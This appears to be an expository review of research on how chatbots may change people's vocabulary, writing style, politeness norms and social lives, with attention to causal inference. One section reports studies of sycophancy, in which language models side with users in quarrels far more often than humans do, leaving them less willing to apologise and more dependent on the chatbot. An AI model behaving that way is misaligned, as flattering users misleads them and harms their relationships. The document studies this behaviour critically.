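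Both groups saw the same messages, so priming alone can't explain the gap. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments with typed and spoken dialogue. Participants in these also copied more when they thought their partner was a computer, especially one presented as less capable. They seem to have been helping what they took to be a limited machine.

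Few people now think of chatbots as poor language users, so Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, expect the extra copying to weaken. Real conversations with ChatGPT fit this prediction. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much users copied ChatGPT from one message to the next, using the difference

P(reply contains a feature, given that the partner's message did) − P(reply contains the feature)

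For example, if users write "not" or another negation in 20% of all replies, but in 28% of replies to messages containing one, the score is 0.08. Across function words such as pronouns and prepositions, users of the English version averaged 0.035, while people talking to people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. Scores for common nouns were also similar, at 0.141 for ChatGPT users and 0.103 to 0.132 for people talking to people, but these partly reflect the topic, since someone asking about dogs will probably mention dogs again whatever ChatGPT says.

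*Mind the Style* (2026) found even less copying. Participants didn't broadly adopt a chatbot's vocabulary or style, although a few features of their language, such as the use of positive emotion words, tended to follow the chatbot's. Neither study followed people into later conversations, which would be necessary to detect internalisation.

### A picture game with assigned synonyms

In April 2026, Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment to test whether people keep using a chatbot's words after a chat ends. They analysed data from 496 participants. Each participant exchanged typed messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4o to work out which of six cartoon images the chatbot had been shown. After learning the answer, the participant described the image aloud.

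Every target image showed an object, an action and an attribute, each with two familiar names. The researchers chose 18 such pairs of names, including "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", and "shiny" and "glossy". Each participant encountered nine of the pairs, and the researchers randomly assigned which word of each pair the chatbot would use. Each assigned word came up four times over 12 rounds.

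Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Next, with no chatbot present, they described three new images aloud for an imagined future player. These images together covered all nine pairs. Finally, they saw a picture for each pair and chose the word they preferred.

| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other word | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 44 |
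| Descriptions of new images | 58% | 23% | 36 (before rounding) |
| Forced choice | 63% | 37% | 26 |

The spoken percentages don't add up to 100 because participants could use both words or neither.

The paper reports the forced-choice effect as 13 points, measured from an even split. The gap between the two words is twice that, 26 points, which is the figure to compare with the spoken results. If nobody reacted against the chatbot by choosing the opposite word, about one choice in four depended on which synonym the chatbot had used.

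The effect was weaker in the forced choice than in speech. The chatbot's word made up about 72% of the uses of either word in the descriptions of new images, compared with 63% of the forced choices. Some participants may have said the chatbot's word when it came to mind first, but preferred their own when they saw both.

Before the forced choice, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496, or 3%, mentioned its choice of synonyms. Others may have noticed without mentioning it, so 3% is probably a minimum. Still, it seems unlikely that most participants were deliberately copying the chatbot's vocabulary.

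### What random assignment settles

Suppose that, whatever they had read, 80% of people would call an object a "mug" and the rest would call it a "cup". If the chatbot says "mug" to half of the participants and "cup" to the other half, 80% of the first half and 20% of the second will use the chatbot's word, an average of 50%. The other 50% will use the word it didn't say. Existing preferences therefore cancel out, and a gap as large as 44 or 36 points must come from the chatbot's choice of words.

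Random assignment rules out the explanation that the chatbot's wording only reflected an existing trend in language use. The podcast study could test this only indirectly, by using false release dates for the chatbot.

Participants were also doing more than repeating the last message. They had read the chatbot's words, and later spoke them when talking about images they hadn't discussed with it. They were addressing an imagined human, so they had no reason to choose words that would suit a machine.

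However, the experiment shows only that this can happen, not how much of the rise of "delve" or "meticulous" in podcasts happened this way.

### What one short session leaves open

Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure strengthens a word in long-term memory. Three minutes of puzzles is a short test of long-term memory. The effect fell by nearly a fifth, from 44 to 36 points, between the game and the new images. If it kept falling by a fifth every five minutes, only about 3 points would remain after an hour. But the change of images could have caused the drop, and the effect might then not have declined further for weeks. One later measurement isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

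The setting also stayed much the same. Participants were still describing cartoons for another player to identify, and may have treated "mug" as the right word for this game. A better test of lasting change would have participants talk about their own kitchens a week later, to someone unconnected with the study.

Participants had also practised the words during the game. Each pair came up four times, and participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time, so on average they had said it aloud two or three times. The later effect may depend partly on this practice. Many people who read a chatbot's answer never say any of it aloud, so they might retain less.

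The choice of words may matter even more. Yakura's team deliberately used familiar synonyms that don't differ strongly in formality. Switching from "cup" to "mug" takes a speaker no effort and attracts no attention. "Delve" is rarer and more formal than "look into", and many listeners now associate it with AI, so someone who readily adopts "mug" might not adopt "delve".

The chatbot was also instructed never to repeat a participant's synonym, so if someone asked about a cup, it would answer about a mug. ChatGPT, by contrast, usually repeats users' words. In Blevins's data, its score for copying users' nouns was 0.442, more than three times the users' score for copying ChatGPT. In ordinary use, a chatbot may therefore reinforce the words people already use and have more influence when it introduces a subject or edits their text.

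About 91% of participants spoke English as their first language, and all of them came from an online platform for paid research. People still learning English might copy more, since they have fewer established habits, but this study included too few of them to test this.

### Chatbots compared with people

The experiment had no human partner, so it can't show whether a chatbot changes people's wording more than another person would. Yakura and colleagues say their 36-point effect is similar to those in studies of conversations between people, but those studies used different words and tasks. A third group playing with a person who followed the same vocabulary rules would have allowed a direct comparison.

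Even if a chatbot is no more influential than a friend, it talks to far more people. Yakura's team illustrated this with a simulation of 2,000 speakers, each linked to about six others. At first, 10% preferred a certain synonym. Speakers then repeatedly copied randomly chosen neighbours, with an occasional random reset. The team added a hub that always used the synonym and was linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. The synonym spread much further than when a single ordinary speaker always used it, and it reached people with no link to the hub.

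The simulation shows how chatbots could affect people who never use them. But it assumes that speakers keep each copied word until they copy another or reset, and the experiment tested this persistence over only a few minutes.

### Writing with suggestions on the screen

An experiment can show that AI changes a text without showing that it changes the writer. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English. Participants wrote about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose some of them to receive autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey and which they could accept with the Tab key.

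The AI suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The significance test overstates the certainty because it treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The suggestions also moved Indians' texts towards unaided American texts more than they moved Americans' texts towards unaided Indian ones, though both shifts were small.

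A classifier gave clearer results for the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references. It identified the writer's country for 83% of emails written without AI, but only 60% of those written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55% of the time.

The content also changed. Accounts of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, written without AI mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those written with AI included more about family gatherings and exchanging gifts. The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant named sushi as a favourite without AI, but it appeared in three texts written with AI. Three texts are too few to show that what people said they liked had changed.

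These results could occur without participants internalising the model's style. On average, 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts came from accepted suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans. If half of everyone's text comes from the same model, the texts will become more alike even if the half that participants write themselves doesn't change. Participants also didn't do an unaided writing task at the end of the experiment, so it is unknown whether any of the American style remained.

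Agarwal and colleagues' keystroke logs recorded which characters came from suggestions, so they could compare only the words participants typed themselves. If those words had also moved towards American usage, the suggestions would have influenced more than the text participants accepted by pressing Tab. This might still be short-lived alignment, because participants could see the suggestions while typing.

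### From minutes to weeks

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed people for longer. In a seven-day experiment, 61 college students did creative tasks either alone or with ChatGPT, and the researchers tested them again without it on the seventh and thirtieth days. The students who used ChatGPT performed more creatively, but they lost this advantage when they worked without it. Their work also became more alike, and it remained so after they stopped using ChatGPT.

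Because the follow-up tested students without ChatGPT, this study is better evidence of a lasting effect than the autocomplete study, but it concerns creative content more than wording. A student might remember an idea from ChatGPT and express it in different words, or keep a phrase and forget the idea. With only 61 students, a few who kept returning to the same ideas could also have strongly affected the result.

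A longer study of wording would have to prompt people to use particular words, because those words come up too rarely in ordinary conversation. Recording 500 people for ten minutes each would produce 83 hours of speech and, at the rate Anderson and colleagues found in podcasts, perhaps three uses of "delve". Researchers could instead ask people to describe pictures, each selected to prompt a particular word choice. They could have participants' chatbots use assigned synonyms for several weeks, then ask participants to describe pictures a day, a week and a month after their last exposure to those words.

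Researchers could also have chatbot users stop using chatbots for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had one group abstain from AI and surveyed participants again two weeks after the abstinence ended. The survey, which 442 people completed, covered their well-being and AI use, not their language. Those who had abstained were still using ChatGPT less than before the experiment. Adding speech tests before, during and after such a break would show whether people use chatbot words less once they stop seeing them. The comparison group would be essential, because a word can also go out of fashion during the study.

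## Politeness, social behaviour and norms

A text search can find every "delve" in a million transcripts, but not every apology. "Sorry" can express regret, ask someone to repeat themselves or introduce an insult, and people also make up after a quarrel without words, for example by doing the washing-up. Politeness also depends on the relationship, so "Pass the salt" is fine between sisters but abrupt between strangers. Most exchanges between couples, neighbours and colleagues leave no record, so researchers can't compare current ones with those from before ChatGPT.

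Social norms are even harder to observe, because they are expectations about behaviour. People may keep apologising out of habit after they stop expecting apologies from one another, or stop apologising while still believing they should.

### Measuring what people approve of

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) defines a social norm as a population's shared perception of how appropriate different actions are. It distinguishes injunctive norms (what people ought to do) from descriptive norms (what people usually do). The two can differ, as when everyone in an office looks at their phones during meetings but agrees that it's rude.

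A survey can ask about each kind of norm separately: "How many of your colleagues do this?" and "How many of them think it's acceptable?" A question about the respondent's own opinion measures neither. Respondents have little reason to think hard about other people's views, and may just give their own or the answer that sounds best.

Krupka and Weber solved this by making the question a guessing game. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They can earn money by matching other participants' ratings. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an action, but thinks most people object to it, does best by rating it inappropriate.

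Researchers then turn the ratings into numbers, using the scores in the table below, which *How To Start a Grassroots Movement* (2022) also adopts. Suppose 100 people rate the act of having a chatbot write an apology to a friend, and another 100 people rate it three years later:

| Rating | Score | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate | −1 | 10 people | 5 people |
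| Somewhat inappropriate | −1/3 | 30 people | 20 people |
| Somewhat appropriate | 1/3 | 40 people | 45 people |
| Very appropriate | 1 | 20 people | 30 people |
| Average score | | 0.13 | 0.33 |

In this invented example, the act has become more acceptable. The spread of answers matters as well as the average. If half the participants had chosen "very appropriate" and half "very inappropriate", the average would be zero even though they shared no norm.

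The ratings are useful partly because they help predict behaviour. Krupka and Weber assume that the value a person places on an action *a* is

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*)

where *V*(*π*(*a*)) is the value of the money it brings, *N*(*a*) is its average appropriateness score, and *γ* is how much the person cares about norms. They collected ratings from one group and used them to explain the choices of others in dictator games, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. Players were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

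Self-interest doesn't seem to distort the ratings much. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) collected ratings separately from the players who split the money, the players who received it and people with no stake, and found similar norms in all three groups.

The same method can measure norms about AI. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 1,153 participants rated 11 ways of splitting £10. Some rated splits made by a person, and others rated splits made by a language model on a person's behalf. Each participant could earn £0.50 for matching the most common answer. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new participants every year or so to find out whether such norms are changing.

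A weakness of the game is that it rewards matching other people's guesses, whether or not those guesses are right. If everyone wrongly believes that most people despise chatbot-written apologies, they will all win by rating those apologies inappropriate.

### Suggested replies and what partners think of them

Before chatbots wrote whole messages, email and messaging apps offered smart replies, which were short suggested answers that a user could send with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied how they affected conversation. The experiment is still useful because it separated the effects of using AI from the effects of being suspected of using it.

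In the first of two experiments, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers decided at random whether each person would see Google's smart replies, and didn't tell participants whether their partner saw them. Afterwards, participants rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used smart replies.

Participants were poor at guessing their partner's use of smart replies. The correlation between their guesses and actual use was 0.22, so actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in the guesses. The more participants suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative they thought the partner was and the less affiliation they felt. But a bad impression may have caused the suspicion, since someone who finds a partner cold may conclude that a machine is writing the replies.

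Measuring the effect of actual use is also difficult, because friendly people might send more smart replies. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something random that changes how much people use the suggestions, which in this case was whether the partner had access to them. For example, access might raise the share of smart replies among the partner's messages by 20 percentage points and the partner's rating by 0.2 points. If access affects ratings only through use, going from no smart replies to only smart replies would then raise the rating by 0.2/0.20, or one point.

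By this method, actual use of smart replies made partners seem more cooperative (*p* = 0.018) and increased the affiliation participants felt towards them (*p* = 0.007). People apparently liked the effect of smart replies as long as they didn't suspect their partner was using them. *Human 2.0?*, a later review, reports that people often see less effort and sincerity in a message they believe AI helped to write, especially an emotional one. If more people now assume that AI is involved, any benefit to the sender may have shrunk.

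It is less clear whether smart replies changed what people wrote themselves. In the first experiment, participants whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positive messages, even when the researchers counted only messages that participants had composed themselves (*p* = 0.031). In the second, 291 pairs received positive suggestions, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. But when the researchers left out the smart replies, the four groups' messages hardly differed in tone (*p* = 0.78), so most of the difference came from participants sending the suggested replies.

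Both experiments scored tone with software that relies mainly on a list of positive and negative words. The software would probably score a sarcastic "great, thanks a lot" as positive, so it measures emotion only roughly and politeness poorly.

### Flattering chatbots and apologies

Chatbots may also affect behaviour through the advice they give. If someone asks who was right in a quarrel with their sister, the chatbot may be too quick to take their side. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 language models and tested its effect on people.

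They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since it matches the average of the differences for their three datasets: 48 for general requests for advice, 51 for personal conflicts and 47 for descriptions of harmful acts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design, and the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.

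Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared a sycophantic reply, which endorsed the user's actions, with one that disapproved of them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference that sycophancy made on seven-point scales:

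| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect on willingness to make amends was about a third as large for real conflicts as for the imagined ones in the first experiment. A chatbot's opinion may influence people less in real conflicts because they know much more about their own quarrels than they could learn from a short description.

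Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than choosing a number on a scale. The researchers didn't check whether participants later made up with the other person.

Labelling the same flattering reply as human or AI made no significant difference to its effect on participants' judgment or willingness to make amends, although they trusted the supposed human more. A flattering friend could presumably do the same harm. Chatbots would do more harm if they flatter more often than the people someone would otherwise have asked. The Reddit comparison can't show whether they do, because strangers on a forum may be harsher than close friends.

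The experiments also had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, average willingness to make amends was about 4.9 after a disapproving conversation and 4.4 after a sycophantic one. This difference could mean that sycophancy made people less willing to make amends, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Asking participants the same question before the chat, or including a group that had no conversation, would help distinguish these possibilities.

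Studies of a single conversation also can't measure the effects of months of flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study with a census-matched American sample. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. The three-week study shows that the effect isn't confined to the minutes after a chat, but people who enjoy their friends' company less may still treat them just as well.

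### Loneliness and time with other people

Chatbots could change social life by reducing the time people spend together, even if manners stay the same. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

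On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could have been responsible.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they were at the start of the study. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. For example, someone whose partner moves out partway through may become lonelier and therefore talk to ChatGPT more.

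The comparison between text and voice looks more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to one or the other. Voice users were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, a tiny difference given that starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. The researchers also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment had affected. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and expressive-voice users 6.16. If the expressive voice kept lonely people talking, text and voice users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot are different kinds of people, and the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

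Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day across the whole trial, barely more than the required minimum. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports an experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (*p* = 0.028), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social interactions each day, a difference that grew over the two weeks, and did not report working less.

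One explanation is that people without a chatbot ask each other for help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written responses mentioned turning to people instead of AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. Other participants said they spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversations.

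Participants knew which group they were in and could have reported being more sociable because they expected to be. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out. This would bias the result if the less lonely members of the one-day group were the ones who left, although adjusting for dropout gave similar estimates.

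Everyone in the experiment was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for company might have refused, and might react differently to losing it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. This is consistent with the abstinence experiment, but the survey study did not randomly assign use.

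### Whether manners towards machines carry over

Before ChatGPT, parents worried that children who gave orders to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa would start giving orders to people. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a habit learned from a machine would carry over to conversations with people. The study involved 22 children aged five to ten, according to the University of Washington (2021). A talking agent sometimes slowed its speech, and the children learned to say "bungo" to speed it up. Later, a parent and a researcher each slowed their speech while talking to the child.

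Most of the children said "bungo" to their parents, but as a joke or a game. Only 18% said it to the researcher, according to The Loh Down on Science, and many waited patiently for the researcher to finish. The children had learned the habit but used it differently depending on who was listening.

This is reassuring, but it's weak evidence that manners never carry over. The 18% figure represents only four of 22 children, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%. The children also knew they had learned the new word "bungo" from a machine, while a child who gradually stops saying "please" has no such reminder. Hiniker told GeekWire that voice assistants might still influence children in subtle ways.

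The children's behaviour also depended on recognising that they should treat a machine and a stranger differently. Newer chatbots may blur that distinction. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) describes interviews, cited by Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with parents whose children were convinced a person was inside the computer or phone. These interviews can't show how common this belief is or whether it affects how children treat people. Repeating the "bungo" experiment with a current chatbot would be a better test.

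In September 2026, several articles warned that adults were becoming more like machines. In *A New AI Threat to Worry About*, Stillman (2026) describes how a customer might drop slang and metaphor to make a customer service bot understand, and then keep the habit. The source, a paper by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues in *AI & Society*, calls the result "robotoid humanness". The University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, presents this as something the researchers "found".

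The paper is theoretical. Stillman reports that the researchers ran no experiments, and ScienceAlert likewise describes the idea as something the team "theorizes". It is plausible that people simplify their language for chatbots, since people in older experiments adapted their wording to computers they thought were limited. The claim that they go on talking this way to other people is untested. The pressure to simplify may also be weakening, because current chatbots understand slang and incomplete sentences much better than older customer service bots did.

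### Instruments for tracking a population

No published study appears to have tracked politeness, apologies or the norms around them across a whole population from before ChatGPT to the present. Ibrahim and colleagues followed a representative sample for only three weeks, and the abstinence experiment followed volunteers for five weeks. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies examine AI's effects on social relationships. Four existing instruments could help fill the gap.

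**Conversation recordings** can date from before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues' podcasts, for example, start in 2017. Raters could count how often speakers interrupt, thank each other or acknowledge a point before disagreeing. They shouldn't know when a conversation took place, and should rate old and new recordings in random order, because their standards of politeness may change as they work. The conversations must also be of the same kind. If a podcast switches from friendly interviews to debates, its guests will interrupt more even if people's manners haven't changed. Podcast guests also know they have an audience, so they may be more polite than they are at home.

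**Repeated surveys** can measure norms directly, if researchers put identical questions to a new random sample each year. In the example of the chatbot-written apology, individual scores in the first survey have a standard deviation of 0.6. With *n* people in each survey, the standard error of the change between two surveys is about

0.6 × √(2/*n*)

With 100 people per survey, the standard error is 0.085, so a change of 0.1 in the average would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 people, it is 0.027, and the same change would be clear. A survey that starts now can't measure what people thought in 2021, and their memories of it wouldn't be reliable, so researchers would need to find older surveys that asked similar questions.

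**Economic games** measure what people do when kindness costs them money. If players in a dictator game share less in 2030 than in 2026, under Krupka and Weber's equation this could mean that keeping the money has become more acceptable, which would change *N*, or that people care less about doing what is acceptable, which would lower *γ*. Running the guessing game alongside the dictator game each time would help to distinguish these explanations. Splitting money with a stranger is very different from apologising to a sister, so the games would need to include situations closer to everyday life.

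**Time-use diaries** ask people to list what they did during a day and who was with them. The American Time Use Survey has collected them since 2003, so it has a long baseline from before ChatGPT. Diaries could show whether people spend less time together or seek less help from each other, but not how they treat each other when they meet.

Researchers should check diaries of chatbot use against usage records where possible. The lasting drop in AI use after the abstinence experiment, for example, was self-reported. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. This smaller sample may have been too small to detect a real difference, or people who had recently given up AI may have underestimated how much they had gone back to it.

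## What it takes to show that chatbots are the cause

Words that chatbots favour have become more common in papers, news and podcasts since November 2022, but much else changed over the same years. To show that chatbots are the cause, a study has to deal with six other explanations:

- **Earlier trends.** The word was already becoming more common and would have continued to do so.
- **Different people.** The later texts or recordings come from a different mix of writers or speakers.
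- **Different topics.** People use the word more because they have something new to discuss.
- **Transcription.** New software writes down the same speech differently.
- **Direct use.** A chatbot supplied the word, so the text changed but the writer's own habits didn't.
- **An existing fashion.** People had begun to favour the word, chatbots learned it from them, and the chatbots then sped up its spread.

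The table gives a rough judgement of how far each study rules these out. A dash means the problem can't arise, because written text needs no transcription.

| Study | Earlier trends | Different people | Different topics | Transcription | Direct use | Existing fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues, biomedical abstracts | mostly | no | mostly | – | no | no |
| Hubarava and Ineichen, preprint abstracts | partly | no | mostly | – | no | no |
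| Juzek, news in 34 languages | partly | no | partly | – | no | no |
| Lee, Korean abstracts | mostly | partly | partly | – | no | no |
| Sourati and colleagues, variety of style | partly | no | no | – | no | no |
| Yakura and colleagues, podcasts | mostly | partly | partly | yes | mostly | partly |
| Yakura and colleagues, picture game | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The picture game rules out all six explanations because the researchers chose the chatbot's synonyms at random, but it covers only one short session. The other studies measure real changes in language, but each leaves at least one of the explanations open. Hubarava and Ineichen are careful to say that they tested for changes in trend "without attributing individual changes to LLM use".

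The studies are stronger evidence together than separately, because an alternative explanation that works for one often fails for another. New transcription software can't explain changes in abstracts, and pasting from a chatbot can't explain changes in unscripted talk. Still, different studies' results could have different explanations, and a change in who writes or speaks could affect every study except the picture game.

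### When the collection changes

Google Books shows how a change in word frequency can mislead. Its second version covers 8 million books, and researchers have used it to trace two centuries of culture through word frequencies. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) points out that the corpus is like a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that nobody read. One prolific author can also noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase.

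Scientific texts also made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. The capitalised word "Figure", common in captions and cross-references, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Suppose scientific texts use "Figure" 500 times per million words and other books use it 20 times. If the scientific share grows from 10% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 68 to 212 per million, even though no one has changed how they write. Adding more books with the same mix wouldn't remove this effect.

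Chatbots could also change the mix of authors. If they let more people publish in English, the language of journals would change even if every earlier author wrote as before. Someone studying what readers see should count this as an effect of chatbots, but someone studying whether individuals have changed should exclude it.

A change in transcription software can make speech in recordings appear to change even when people are talking the same way. Yakura and colleagues used a single transcription model. It gets about 5% of words wrong, but a constant error rate can't produce a sudden rise in 2023.

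### False dates and existing fashions

With enough data, almost any time series seems to change at almost any date. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) tracked 175 features of 451 million headlines and links from news websites. After the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, 104 features showed a significant, sustained change. But 91 of these also changed significantly at the release of an earlier model, such as GPT-2, which few journalists can have used. The study excluded those 91, leaving 13. This exclusion may be too strict, since ChatGPT could shift a feature that had already shifted in 2019, but without it the study would have reported eight times as many changes.

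A test with false dates is less useful for ruling out an existing fashion. Utami and Sasano suggest that chatbots amplify a trend that was already making academic English more uniform. For speech, the false dates in the podcast study are good evidence against a strong earlier fashion, but the test could have missed a weak one. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes a simulation in which words gain popularity simply because they have been gaining popularity. If real words behave this way, a chatbot might only speed up a rise that would have happened anyway.

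### Almost everyone was exposed at once

A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. Researchers studying chatbots have no such comparison group, because OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world on the same day. They can compare people with more and less exposure instead, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the more exposed group) − (change in the less exposed group)

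Suppose a marker word gains 5 uses per million words among heavy chatbot users and 2 among light users. The estimated effect of chatbots is the difference, 3 uses per million. This is right if the light users' increase would have happened without chatbots. If chatbots caused that increase too, the true effect on heavy users is 5.

In *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) applied this method to physics abstracts. They found that non-native speakers' English improved significantly after ChatGPT's release. Writing style changed significantly among speakers of Latin and Ural-Altaic languages, but not among speakers of Germanic languages. This fits the idea that people use chatbots most where they need the most help.

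Native speakers use chatbots too, so comparing non-native authors with them would miss any effect that both groups share. The comparison also works only if the two groups' English was changing at the same rate before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano's results make this doubtful for academic English in general, because traces of authors' native languages were already fading by then. Xu and colleagues report that the improvement remained after they accounted for other factors. Even so, abstracts can't show whether the authors' own English improved or ChatGPT corrected it.

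An unsuitable comparison group can make an existing trend look like an effect of ChatGPT. To test whether people had stopped asking each other for advice, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared communities that answer factual questions with communities, such as those for hobbies, that AI can't easily replace. The study then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. The types of community had already been diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The study's largest estimate, an 18% fall in posts to communities for idle curiosity, matched the trend from before the release.

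AI-written posts grew too little to hide a decline in human posts as large as those earlier studies had reported. They grew by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones, and hiding even the smallest of those declines would have taken 5.1 points.

### Influence spreads to the comparison group

People who never use a chatbot still hear from people who do. Suppose someone's use of a marker word, per million words, is

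10 + 2 (if they use a chatbot) + 3 × (share of their contacts who use one)

Suppose everyone would say a word 10 times without chatbots. If half of people, including half of everyone's contacts, use chatbots, users say it 13.5 times and non-users 11.5 times. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 2, but the true increase is 3.5 among users and 2.5 on average. The comparison leaves out the 1.5 that everyone picks up from their contacts. If 90% of people used chatbots, it would still give 2, while the true average increase would be 4.5. So comparing users with non-users misses more of the effect as chatbots spread.

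Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Synthetic controls have the same problem, because ChatGPT may also affect the use of the comparison words.

Interference also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 50 colleagues pick up a phrase from the same manager, they are closer to one observation than to 50. With equal groups of *m* people whose results have a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the sample is worth

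(number of people)/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. For 1,000 people in workplaces of 50, with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 170. An analysis that treated them as 1,000 separate cases would report far too much certainty.

### Words also change by chance

The frequency of a word can also change by chance, because people happen to hear one form more often than another and repeat what they heard. Linguists call this drift, a term borrowed from genetics, where it means random changes in how common a gene is. One researcher told Penn Today that before debating which forces changed a language, "we must first ask whether there was any force at all".

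In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, each use of a word copies a randomly chosen use from the previous generation. If a community says "sneaked" or "snuck" a total of 100 times per generation, starting from a 50–50 split, chance typically moves the split by about 5 percentage points in one generation and about 24 points over 25 generations, even though nobody prefers either form. With 10,000 uses per generation, the typical movement over 25 generations is only 2.5 points. Drift is therefore a more serious problem for rare words, such as "delve" in speech.

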